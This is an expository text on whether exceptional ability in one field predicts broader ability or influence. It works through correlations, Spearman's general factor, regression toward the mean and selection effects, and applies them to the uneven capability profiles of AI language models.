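# Whether exceptional ability in one field implies broad capability or influence

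## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People often see someone do one remarkable thing and infer what else that person can do, or how much influence they will have. A chess champion gets a reputation for general brilliance, and the parents of a child who multiplies six-digit numbers in her head start to expect a great career. Psychologists have examined the first inference, from one ability to others, since the early twentieth century, mostly through test scores and studies of experts. People now reason the same way about AI systems, some of which outdo every human at certain tasks and fail at others that look easy.

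*Narrow ability* is skill at one kind of task, whatever else the person or system can do. *Breadth* is how many different kinds of task a person or system does well. *Influence* is the effect a person or system has on the world, through money, office, authority, ideas or direct action.

People start generalising from others' abilities early in life. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a standard experiment in which a preschool child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly, and then prefers to learn new things from the one who was right. That is sensible, and adults do much the same on a larger scale. When the basketball star Michael Jordan took up baseball, it was natural to think he might become great at that too, but he turned out to be much better suited to basketball. In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*,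 the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman takes this as a hint that even athletic ability is not general, though it is only one man's career. Kaufman also points out that people who are great in several fields may be rare because genius is specific to a field, or because mastering one field leaves no time for another.

The AI example is from November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI suggested that AI might be close to superintelligence, or that its skill might hardly extend beyond mathematics and coding, in which case the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

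### Four conclusions people draw from a feat

Someone impressed by a feat may conclude any of these:

- the performer will do it again;
- the performer is good at other things;
- the performer is reliable on easy things;
- the performer will be influential.

These claims need different evidence, even the modest-looking one about repetition. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was, in a thin sense, able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses this case to separate simple ability, which covers whatever an agent does, from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. It also separates local from global abilities. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, with no wind and no distractions, has only a local ability to serve. Likewise, a program that finds one proof in a thousand attempts, with an expert steering it, has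 an ability, but a person relying on it would want to know about the other 999 attempts and the expert's role.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks (2015) argued that people misjudge a machine's other abilities because they see its performance on one task and credit it with the competence a human would need for the same performance. His example was software that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby, and would never mistake a collage of baby body parts for a baby. The software of the time could not reliably point to the baby or avoid that mistake. These were limits of 2015 software, but people can misjudge machines with different limits in the same way.

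AI systems that succeed at hard tasks still fail at easy ones often enough to matter. Among people, hard skills usually rest on easier ones, so reliability on easy tasks seems the safest thing to infer from exceptional ability. Hardly anyone passes a college physics exam without being able to do elementary arithmetic. But the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), credited leading systems with gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and added that they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also describes users who get a correct answer to one question and a plausible, confident, wrong answer to a similar one.

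Influence depends on many things outside the person, such as who controls the money and whether anyone listens. A person can have plenty of intelligence without much power, or the reverse, though people easily confuse the two.

### Three strengths of "implies"

"Implies" is ambiguous too. Write h for the conclusion, e for the feat, and P(h | e) for the probability of h once e is known. Then "e implies h" can mean:

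- e guarantees h: whenever e is true, h is true;
- e makes h likely: P(h | e) is above one half;
- e raises the probability of h: P(h | e) is greater than P(h), however small both may be.

Philosophers call the first relation entailment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation calls the other two *firmness* and *relevance*, and uses a rare disease to show how they differ. To use some invented numbers, suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and a test is positive for everyone who has it and for 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people there will be 100 true positives and 4,995 false ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 2%, which is a big increase, but the patient is still very probably healthy.

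The same is true of feats. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one adult in 10,000 could do original research in mathematics, and that one chess grandmaster in 100 could. Grandmasters would then be a hundred times as likely as adults in general to have this ability, but 99 out of 100 still wouldn't have it. People who disagree about whether chess skill implies mathematical talent may agree on both figures. Just as often, an ability is very likely but the feat is almost no evidence for it. A grandmaster can almost certainly read, but we learn next to nothing about that from the title, since most adults can read anyway.

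Most disputes about exceptional people and machines mix these meanings up. One side cites Michael Jordan's baseball career, which refutes only the claim that exceptional ability in one field guarantees ability in another. The other side cites a positive correlation, which shows only that the first ability makes the second more likely. Neither side has said whether the second ability is more likely than not, which depends on how common it is to begin with. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the difference between firmness and relevance "extremely fundamental" and complained that people sometimes missed it.

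The weakest meaning has two further consequences. First, if a success raises the probability of breadth, a failure must lower it. Someone who would have dismissed an AI system's failure at the Olympiad as irrelevant to its general ability cannot treat its gold medal as evidence of general ability. The two shifts need not be the same size, however. Failing to become a chess champion is very weak evidence about anyone's breadth, because nearly everyone fails. Second, varied evidence counts for more. In the encyclopedia's example, finding a gene in both tigers and elephants is stronger evidence that all mammals have it than finding it in tigers and lions. Likewise, a chess title and a good novel are better evidence of breadth than a chess title and a bridge title.

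### Standard deviation, correlation and the general factor

We can express how extreme a feat is by how many *standard deviations* it lies above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the average, average the squares, and take the square root. IQ tests commonly use a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the average, about 2.3% more than two, and roughly one in 740 more than three.

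A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Let x be a person's distance from the average on one test and y the same person's distance on another. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where Σ means "add up over everyone". People who are above average on both tests, or below on both, push r up, and people who are high on one and low on the other pull it down. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear tendency at all. Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is less than people tend to expect: a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter.

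In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman used this tool on children's abilities. One of his groups came from a preparatory school of 37 boys, most of them bound for Harrow. He had the boys' examination rankings in four subjects, a ranking in music, and his own test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He worked with ranks in place of raw marks. For the boys who took music lessons he got these correlations:

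| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and it has held up far better than one might expect of a result from a few dozen schoolboys. Spearman thought the abilities correlated because they all drew on one common function, which he called general intelligence. The modern *general factor*, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises a positive manifold. One way to compute such a summary is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among people. According to *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026), g typically captures 40 to 60% of the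 variation in a battery of human tests. That is a large share for a single dimension, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

More than one explanation of g fits the statistics. One theory is that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, and another is that abilities help each other develop during childhood, so g need not be a single thing in the head. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares g to physical fitness. Scores on different physical tests would correlate across people, and analysing them would produce a "physical g", even though fitness arises from many interdependent factors.

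A positive manifold also does not rule out people who are strong in one subject and weak in another. Spearman remarked in a footnote that the best musician in this school was "far from standing high intellectually", and he saw no conflict with his results, because a correlation is only a tendency of a certain size. His correlation between mathematics and music was 0.51. If ability in both is normally distributed, about one-third of the boys who are above average in mathematics will be below average in music, compared with half if the two were unrelated.

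### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems discussed in the chapters ahead are *language models*, programs that learn from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT are examples. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, an older benchmark that is widely used, has factual questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, literature and law.

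A benchmark score is an average over questions that somebody chose in advance. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, partly by guessing what the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that, as a result, the model with the better benchmark score can do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus may well ask it single-variable questions too, while asking the first model no calculus questions. The second model will then make more mistakes in practice.

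Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People left their estimates unchanged for most random pairs of questions, so they do not generalise from everything they see. But when the researchers used the data to predict which questions people would give to various models, the larger models did worse where mistakes had serious consequences, because a short, impressive exchange had made people overconfident.

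### Why the population matters

Spearman's correlations describe how a group of boys differed from one another, and they can change in a different group. He knew of similar data from Columbia University, where the correlations between subjects were somewhat smaller. He attributed this to students concentrating on the subjects that served their own plans.

Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Sprinting and jumping may well correlate among people, but a car that outruns every sprinter cannot clear a hurdle. Studies of people can also miss such links, because a correlation can only pick up abilities that vary within the group. Practically every adult can find the baby in a photograph, so no study of adults would report that this goes together with skill at describing photographs, and nobody would think to check. Yet a machine can have one of these abilities without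 the other. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises researchers who look for g in AI systems by analogy with humans. It argues that factor analysis cannot identify a unique cause even in people, and that the analogy imports human assumptions about which abilities count. AI models may have a positive manifold of their own, but researchers would have to test the models to find out.

People seem to make the opposite assumption. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 participants answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. The researchers matched the AI systems to the people for accuracy on each topic. Participants still expected an AI that did well on one topic to do well on the others, much more than they expected this of a person,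 even after repeated feedback on the actual scores. This was one trivia task with the models of early 2023, and attitudes may have shifted since. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants relied less on an AI tool after seeing more errors, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more. An exploratory analysis found signs of an effect of difficulty mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, which would fit with the rest having already learned not to expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as people do.

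*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a reason why human intuition does badly here: people succeed at tasks through processes such as monitoring their own thinking, and current models lack some of these processes. A model's success on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next.

### An order of work

Someone judging a particular feat can start by estimating how common a second ability is in the relevant population and how strongly it correlates with the one on display. If the performer is available for testing, the next step is to measure the second ability directly, since a direct score is better evidence than an inference from the first ability. It then helps to look at known cases, such as what earlier prodigies went on to do or how other AI models with similar results performed on other tasks. After that comes the question of how the performer acquired the ability,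 because ten years of practice at one board game and a general quickness at learning can produce the same result but suggest different expectations about other tasks. Influence is a separate question to consider last, using evidence about money, office, access, and whether other people act on what the performer produces.

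## Estimating other abilities from one extreme score

If we know how exceptional a person is at one thing and how strongly that ability correlates with another, we can use a short formula to estimate how good they probably are at the other. The estimate is a starting point that a direct test of the second ability would replace.

### The formula

Measure both abilities in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that each follows the normal curve, and that a plot of one against the other forms the usual tilted oval of dots. Call the person's score on the first ability x and the correlation r. Among all the people who score x on the first ability, scores on the second again follow a normal curve, with

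average = r · x

standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

To see where the two terms come from, write the second score as

y = r · x + √(1 − r²) · e

where e stands for everything that affects the second ability and has nothing to do with the first. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Once we know x, the first part is fixed and only e can vary. Since e averages zero, the best guess is r · x. The multiplier on e has to be √(1 − r²) because the squared standard deviations of independent parts add up, and r² + (1 − r²) = 1, which keeps the standard deviation of the second ability at 1 in the population as a whole.

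The first term pulls the estimate toward the average, because r is less than 1 for any two different abilities. This is *regression toward the mean*. The second term is the estimate's typical error, which falls slowly as r rises. With r = 0.5 it is still 0.87, so knowing the first score reduces the error by only 13%. The typical error doesn't depend on x, so a second ability is as hard to predict for a genius as for anyone else.

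The same calculation works with raw test scores. The teaching text *Joint Normal Distributions* gives the example of university students whose SAT mathematics scores average 640 with a standard deviation of 80, and whose reading scores average 610 with a standard deviation of 70. The correlation is 0.7. A student with 720 in mathematics is one standard deviation above average, so we expect a reading score 0.7 standard deviations above average, which is 659, with a standard deviation of 50 points. About one in six such students will score below average in reading.

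People of extreme height have relatives who are, on average, less extreme, because extreme height requires several factors to act in the same direction and a relative shares only some of them. *The Regression Equation* gives a correlation of 0.5 between the heights of fathers and sons in one data set collected by Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who gave regression its name. By the formula, fathers two standard deviations above average have sons who average only one above. The formula also works in reverse, giving sons two standard deviations above average fathers who average only one above, so regression is not a force pulling families toward the middle.

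### A person four standard deviations above average

About one person in 31,600 reaches +4 on the first ability. If r = 0.5, someone at that level has an expected score of +2 on the second ability, and so must beat the expectation by 2 to reach +4 there too. That is 2.31 times the spread of 0.87, and about one case in 96 on a normal curve lies that far up. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

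| Correlation | Expected second score | Spread | Chance of +2 or higher | Chance of +4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 1 in 31,600 |
| 0.24 | +0.96 | 0.97 | 14% | 1 in 1,150 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | 0.87 | 50% | 1 in 96 |
| 0.7 | +2.8 | 0.71 | 87% | 1 in 22 |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | 0.44 | over 99.9% | 1 in 6 |

In every row, a person at +4 on one ability is unlikely to reach +4 on the other. Even at a correlation of 0.9, higher than any in Spearman's table of schoolboys, five out of six fall short. But a +4 on the first ability greatly raises the chance of a +4 on the second, as the last column shows. With r = 0.5, the person is about 330 times as likely to reach it as a random member of the population. Even with r = 0.24, roughly what psychologists find between chess skill and some reasoning tests, the person is 27 times as likely. In the terms of the previous chapter, the feat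 is highly relevant to the conclusion but doesn't make it firm.

At r = 0.7, a judge can therefore safely claim that someone with one extreme score is probably well above average in the other ability too, but no correlation in the table makes it safe to claim that the person is probably a genius at both.

### Why the tails come apart

Gregory Lewis (2014) made much the same argument with pictures in *Why the tails come apart*, and readers' comments improved it. Lewis had noticed that people at the far end ("tail") of one distribution are rarely as far out on a related one. The very best tennis players didn't hit the fastest recorded serves. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but don't play in the NBA. The richest people tend to be clever, but not the cleverest.

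Trade-offs could explain individual cases. For example, very tall players may be clumsy, or working on the serve may mean neglecting the backhand. Lewis expects such trade-offs to be common, but thinks it would be strange if every case had one. He gives a general explanation based on plotting one ability against the other. The dots form an oval, which gets narrower as the correlation gets stronger but doesn't come to a point in the top right corner. The dot furthest to the right, which represents the person who is best at the first ability, is therefore usually below the highest dot, which represents the person who is best at the second.

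The oval and the formula turn out to be the same thing. For jointly normal scores, each line of equal density is an ellipse:

x² − 2rxy + y² = constant

The edge of the ellipse is vertical at its rightmost point, and calculus shows that y = r · x there. So the height of that point is the expected second score.

One commenter used this to correct the essay's diagram. Lewis had drawn the line for predicting an outcome parallel to a 45-degree line, but it should run through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse. He later revised the drawing. Another commenter found an algebra error. Lewis also treats the two sets of scores as arrows in a space of many dimensions, with the correlation as the cosine of the angle between them. He writes that an r² of 0.5 puts the arrows sixty degrees apart, so that a score of +4 on the first ability predicts +2 on the second. But the cosine equals r,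 not r². An r² of 0.5 means an r of 0.71, so +4 predicts +2.8. Lewis's result requires an r of 0.5, which means the first ability accounts for a quarter of the variation in the second, not half as he says.

Several readers said that the whole phenomenon was just regression toward the mean. That is nearly right, since both follow from a correlation below 1. But regression concerns the average of everyone at +4, while Lewis was asking who comes top. Another reader objected that "regression" and "ellipse" describe the pattern without explaining it, because the tosses after a lucky run and the heights of a tall father's sons both regress toward the mean, but for quite different reasons.

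Lewis does offer a cause, in a toy model. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (+4), the normal curve suggests about 430 are at +3. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected maximum of ten random draws at about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and that of 430 draws at about 3. The highest combined score is therefore about 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 in the +4 group and 3 + 3 = 6 in the +3 group. The richest person will probably come from the less intelligent group because it is much larger, although the +4 group is still richer on average by one point.

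So the best guess is still that the person with the higher first score will also have the higher second score. In Lewis's example, if you know only their heights, you should expect a man who is 6′11″ to be better at basketball than one who is 6′4″.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also gives the chance that one person comes top on both abilities. In a group of two with a correlation of 0.5, the chance is two in three. An even chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 in a group of ten and about 0.91 in a group of a hundred. For any correlation below 1, the chance falls toward zero as the group grows. So A can matter for B even when the best person at A isn't the best at B, which would happen in a large enough group even if the correlation were 0.9999.

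The same source's simulations suggest that the benefit of a correlation grows with group size, although the source says it fades until the chance is no better than 1/n, the figure for unrelated abilities in a group of n. With r = 0.25, the top scorer on one ability is 1.2 times as likely as chance to be top on the other in a group of two, and 2.2 times as likely in a group of twenty. In the table above, too, a double distinction gets rarer further out, while the advantage over a random person gets bigger.

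### Narrow samples and noisy scores

Published correlations are often too low to use in the formula. One reason is *range restriction*. Suppose the correlation between two abilities is 0.5 in the whole population, but a researcher studies only people above +2 on the first. Their scores on the first ability vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.34, while everything else that affects the second ability varies as much as before. The correlation in this sample is therefore only about 0.19.

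The abilities are still just as closely related, and we should still expect a second score of +2 from someone at +4. But a judge who multiplies the study's 0.19 by 4 will expect only +0.76. A sample whose scores are much less spread out than the population's is a warning sign of this error. If the researcher reports both spreads, we can apply a standard correction, which assumes that the relation is a straight line across the full range of scores.

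As one of Lewis's commenters pointed out, this effect, called range restriction, is not specific to the tails. The correlation will also be weak within a narrow vertical strip through the middle of a scatter plot. Range restriction matters most with elite groups because people like to study them, and it is part of the dispute over whether the best young performers become the best adults.

Unreliable scores also lower a correlation. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. With independent errors in the two measures,

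observed r = true r × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Job performance is a good example, because researchers often measure it by asking supervisors to rate workers. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) discuss a widely used estimate of 0.52 for the agreement between supervisors rating the same worker, from a meta-analysis with a total sample of 14,650. If an ability correlated 0.5 with how well people really did their jobs, a perfect test of it would correlate only 0.36 with one supervisor's ratings. Other researchers think 0.52 is too low. If they are right, using it to correct for disagreement between supervisors produces correlations that are too high.

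Correcting the correlation for noise in the measure of the second ability is appropriate when estimating how good a person really is at it, but not when predicting their next rating, which will be noisy too. Noise in the first score already lowers the uncorrected correlation, so combining a raw score of +4, which is partly luck, with a fully corrected correlation makes the estimate too high. Researchers can measure how noisy a score is by testing the same people twice or having two people rate them.

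### Filters that create or reverse a correlation

A *selection effect* can do more than weaken a correlation. Take 100 school leavers, and class each as strong or weak in mathematics and in writing:

| | Strong in writing | Weak in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in mathematics | 40 | 10 |
| Weak in mathematics | 10 | 40 |

Suppose 100 people apply to a college, and half of them are strong in mathematics. Of those 50, 80% are also strong in writing, compared with 20% of the rest, so the correlation between the two abilities is +0.6. The college admits the 60 applicants who are strong in at least one of the two and rejects the 40 who are weak in both. Among the admitted students, 80% of the strong mathematicians are strong writers, but so are all ten of the weak mathematicians, because otherwise they wouldn't have got in. The correlation among these students is −0.2, and a professor who knew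 only them might conclude that mathematical talent makes people worse at writing.

Statisticians call admission a *collider* because mathematics and writing both affect it. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider distorts the relation between its causes, an effect often called Berkson's paradox. In this example, mathematics alone was enough for admission, so a strong mathematician's chance of also writing well is the same as before the filter, and only the comparison group has changed.

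*The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything* illustrates the same effect with 180 simulated pupils whose intelligence and hard work correlate at about 0.35. The simulation sorts them into six school sets by their results, which depend on both traits. Within each set, the cleverer pupils tend to work less hard. The effect is weaker in the top set because there is no higher set to take the pupils who are outstanding in both. So the most elite groups may be less misleading than groups one level down.

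Asking how people got into the sample can reveal this problem. If both abilities helped them get in, the correlation between those abilities will be lower in the sample than in the whole population, and adding the people who were left out should raise it. Fame selects people in this way, since we hear about people who are brilliant mathematicians or great musicians, and seldom about people who are neither.

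### Whether correlations weaken at high ability

The formula uses a single r for everyone, but Spearman found that test scores correlated less strongly among ordinary children than among children with special educational needs. The idea that the general factor matters less as ability rises is now called *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*. If it holds, a correlation measured in the general population is too high to use for someone exceptional.

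*Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from a hundred years and found that as ability rises, tests correlate less with one another on average and depend less on g. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (2021) describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren that gives an idea of the size of this effect. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning and looked at seven other tests. A single dimension accounted for 36.2% of the variation among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. If all seven tests correlated equally, those shares would mean correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. For our person at +4, the expected second score would be +1.0 with the lower correlation and +1.4 with the higher one.

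Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. They added a g-squared term to their model so that the relationship between g and test scores could curve. A negative coefficient on that term means that each further increase in g adds less to the test score. Of 34 coefficients, 26 were negative, six were indistinguishable from zero and two were positive. Most of the negative ones were small, between −0.04 and −0.16, and they differed by subject. By fifth grade, there was a clear curve for mathematics (−0.12) and none for reading.

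Bardach and colleagues also found that subject-specific abilities mattered more as the children got older. In mathematics, the weight of the specific ability rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, while the weight of g hardly changed. A high mathematics score therefore reflects specifically mathematical ability more in a ten-year-old than in a five-year-old.

Not every study supports the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The general dimension explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to be statistically significant. The pattern might also come from something other than ability. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*,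 simulated test-takers, some of whom were ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. A child who is ill does badly on every test that day, which makes scores in the low group correlate more strongly even if the law is false.

On this evidence, the law is probably real and its effect modest. But studies that split a sample into halves compare people a little above average with people a little below, and they include too few people at +4 to show what happens there. Anyone making an estimate can allow for this by running the formula a second time with a somewhat lower r. A scatter plot that flattens or fans out to the right would be a direct sign of the problem.

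### Unusual tails and lucky winners

Two abilities can each have a bell-shaped distribution and still be related at the extremes in a way their correlation doesn't capture. In the normal model, the further out we go, the smaller the share of people extreme on one ability who are equally extreme on the other, so the extremes become nearly independent. *Second-order expansions for maxima of dynamic bivariate normal copulas* (2017) calls this the model's biggest weakness, because in risk management it can lead people to underestimate the probability of extremes. For example, stock prices in different industries may move more or less separately in ordinary times and then collapse together.

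If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a normal distribution, under 2% of people above +4 on one are also above +4 on the other, and the share keeps falling at higher thresholds. If they instead follow a distribution with heavier tails (the two-variable Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the share levels off at about one in four. One of Lewis's commenters made a similar point with a simulation in which the first ability had very heavy tails and the other influences on the outcome did not. The largest values of that ability predicted the largest outcomes very well, because the other influences were too small to close the gap. If a few people are so far ahead in some field that nobody else's other advantages matter, their second ability may be closer to their first than the formula predicts.

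Counting extreme cases can reveal heavy tails. If performances that should occur once in a million cases turn up every year, the normal curve is wrong. The joint model is wrong if, when r is 0.5, far more than one in 96 of the people at +4 on one ability also reach +4 on the other. Few data sets contain enough people at +4 for this second check.

The last source of error is that we usually pick the performer because of the feat. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls watching ski jumping, where the final score combines two jumps. As Farnam Street retells it, the commentator predicted that a jumper with a great first jump would be tense and do worse on the second, and that one with a bad first jump would relax and do better. The predictions were reasonable, but they didn't depend on the jumpers' nerves, because a great first jump is usually part skill and part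 luck, and the luck doesn't carry over.

Searching through many performers for the best makes this worse. If 200 people have exactly the same ability and differ only in luck on the day, the best of them will still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, but their expected score on a second try is the average. The same thing happens when we search through one person's abilities. Almost everybody is unusually good at something if we don't choose the ability in advance, because someone with twenty unrelated abilities can expect the best of them to be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average.

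A judge should therefore ask how many people tried, how many tasks there were, and who chose the one we heard about. A repeat performance is the best check. If the score drops a lot the second time, x was too high, and so was every estimate of the person's other abilities based on it.

### Why the formula needs new numbers for AI

The formula can produce an estimate for an AI system, but correlations measured among people may not hold for machines. Suppose arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.5 among people, and a pocket calculator's arithmetic is ten standard deviations above the human average. The formula then gives the calculator, which has no vocabulary, an expected vocabulary score five standard deviations above the human average, higher than nearly everyone alive.

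The multiplication is correct, but the correlation was measured in people and need not hold for a machine. Schooling, health and a quick memory often help a person with both arithmetic and vocabulary, but a calculator's arithmetic depends on none of them. Language models are a much less extreme case, since they learn from human writing and do have a vocabulary. But one model is better than another because of its data, computing power, design and training methods, and nobody can work out from human test scores how those factors affect two abilities at once.

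Both x and r must therefore come from a population of AI systems, where x is how far the system scores above the others on the first task and r is how closely scores on the two tasks correlate across systems. A later chapter covers the correlations researchers have measured, which still need to be interpreted with care for three reasons.

AI models are less independent of one another than people are. Ten versions of one company's model share most of their training, so they may count for little more than one observation. A correlation across fifty models from five companies can therefore look much better supported than it is.

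Models also improve with time. If every model released this year beats every model from two years ago on both tasks, scores on the two tasks will correlate strongly over the whole period, even if they are unrelated or negatively related among this year's models. One of Lewis's commenters described the same effect in people, where two traits can correlate negatively within each of several groups but positively across the groups combined. The correlation over all years helps the judge guess how a new model compares with an old one, but choosing between two current models requires the correlation among current models.

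Developers can also change the relation on purpose. If a company trains a model heavily on one kind of task, its score on that task rises for a reason that didn't affect earlier models, and the old correlation may no longer apply. An AI system that makes news is also likely to be well beyond the models used to calculate the correlation, so the formula has to extend a straight line past the last data point. At least thousands of people at +4 could be tested, but a record-breaking AI system may be the only one at its level, in which case it makes sense to test the second ability directly.

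## Measuring how uneven a capability profile is

If testers can give a person or an AI system many kinds of task, they can measure its other abilities instead of estimating them. The full set of scores is its *capability profile*. How uneven the profile looks depends partly on measurement error, the scale, and the choice of tasks, so two careful testers can disagree about how uneven the same person's or system's abilities are.

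### One person's strengths and weaknesses

Psychologists measure a person's profile with a *battery*, a set of separate tests scored on a common scale. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, for example, has subtests for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Each area gets its own score on the same scale as IQ.

The common scale matters because raw scores can mislead. In the previous chapter's SAT example, a university student with 720 in mathematics and 680 in reading is equally good at both compared with the other students, even though the mathematics score is 40 points higher, because each score is one standard deviation above the group's average on that test.

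*Ability tilt* is the difference between two of a person's standardised scores, most often mathematical minus verbal. Someone at +2 in mathematics and +1 in verbal ability has a tilt of +1, and so does someone at 0 and −1. Tilt shows which score is higher, but not how high either score is.

For a longer battery, the standard deviation of a person's scores around their own average measures how uneven their profile is. If every pair of tests correlates at r, this spread is typically about √(1 − r) population standard deviations. With r = 0.5 it is 0.71, or about 11 IQ points, so an ordinary person's profile is quite uneven.

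### How much of a difference is noise

Subtracting one test score from another makes noise a bigger problem, because much of what the two abilities have in common cancels out while the errors in both tests remain.

We can work out how much worse. Let r be the correlation between the two tests and R the average of their reliabilities. A test's reliability is also the share of its variance (the squared standard deviation) that is not error. If both tests have a standard deviation of 1, then

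variance of the difference = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

variance of the error in the difference = 2(1 − R)

The second divided by the first is the share of the difference that is error. What remains is

reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.9, which is good, and correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the difference between the scores is then (0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.67, so a third of the variation in measured tilt is measurement error. If someone's measured tilt is 15 IQ points and the average person's is zero, the best estimate of their true tilt is only 10 points. The measurement error has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, so about one in seven people whose two abilities are equal will show a gap of ten points or more.

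Comparing the highest and lowest scores in a long profile is even riskier. Suppose someone has ten equal abilities and takes ten tests, each with a reliability of 0.9. On average, the highest score will be almost 15 points above the lowest. A psychologist who didn't expect this could easily report a talent and a weakness that don't exist.

If the person takes each test twice and we average the results, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Comparing abilities that have less in common also helps. With r = 0.3, the reliability of the difference is 0.86. With r = 0.9, it would be zero, because the two tests would be measuring the same thing and any difference between the scores would be measurement error.

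### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers usually call an uneven AI profile *jagged*. The word comes from a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven others about an experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and his colleagues called the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

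O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that on 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. He used it to describe the odd fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but still struggled with some very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy admitted that he might have come across it.

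The two phrases describe slightly different things, since the frontier is a boundary between tasks and Karpathy was describing a model. Both depend on what people find easy or hard. Some researchers now use the word more widely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also applies it to cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one, or where more reasoning lowers accuracy. The rest of this chapter is about unevenness across tasks.

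### An intelligence test for AI models

One way to profile an AI system is to give it a test battery designed for people. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 or earlier parts of the Wechsler test, converted into text and image prompts, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. All six models scored above the 99th percentile of people in working memory, but five scored below the 1st in perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81 in perceptual reasoning and 145 in verbal comprehension. That 64-point gap is far too big to be measurement error of the kind described above.

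The human test could not track later models because several had already reached its highest working-memory score of 150. The researchers therefore wrote nine harder subtests with 428 questions. In one, a model has to pick out a matching string of up to 1,600 digits, compared with a maximum of nine in the human version.

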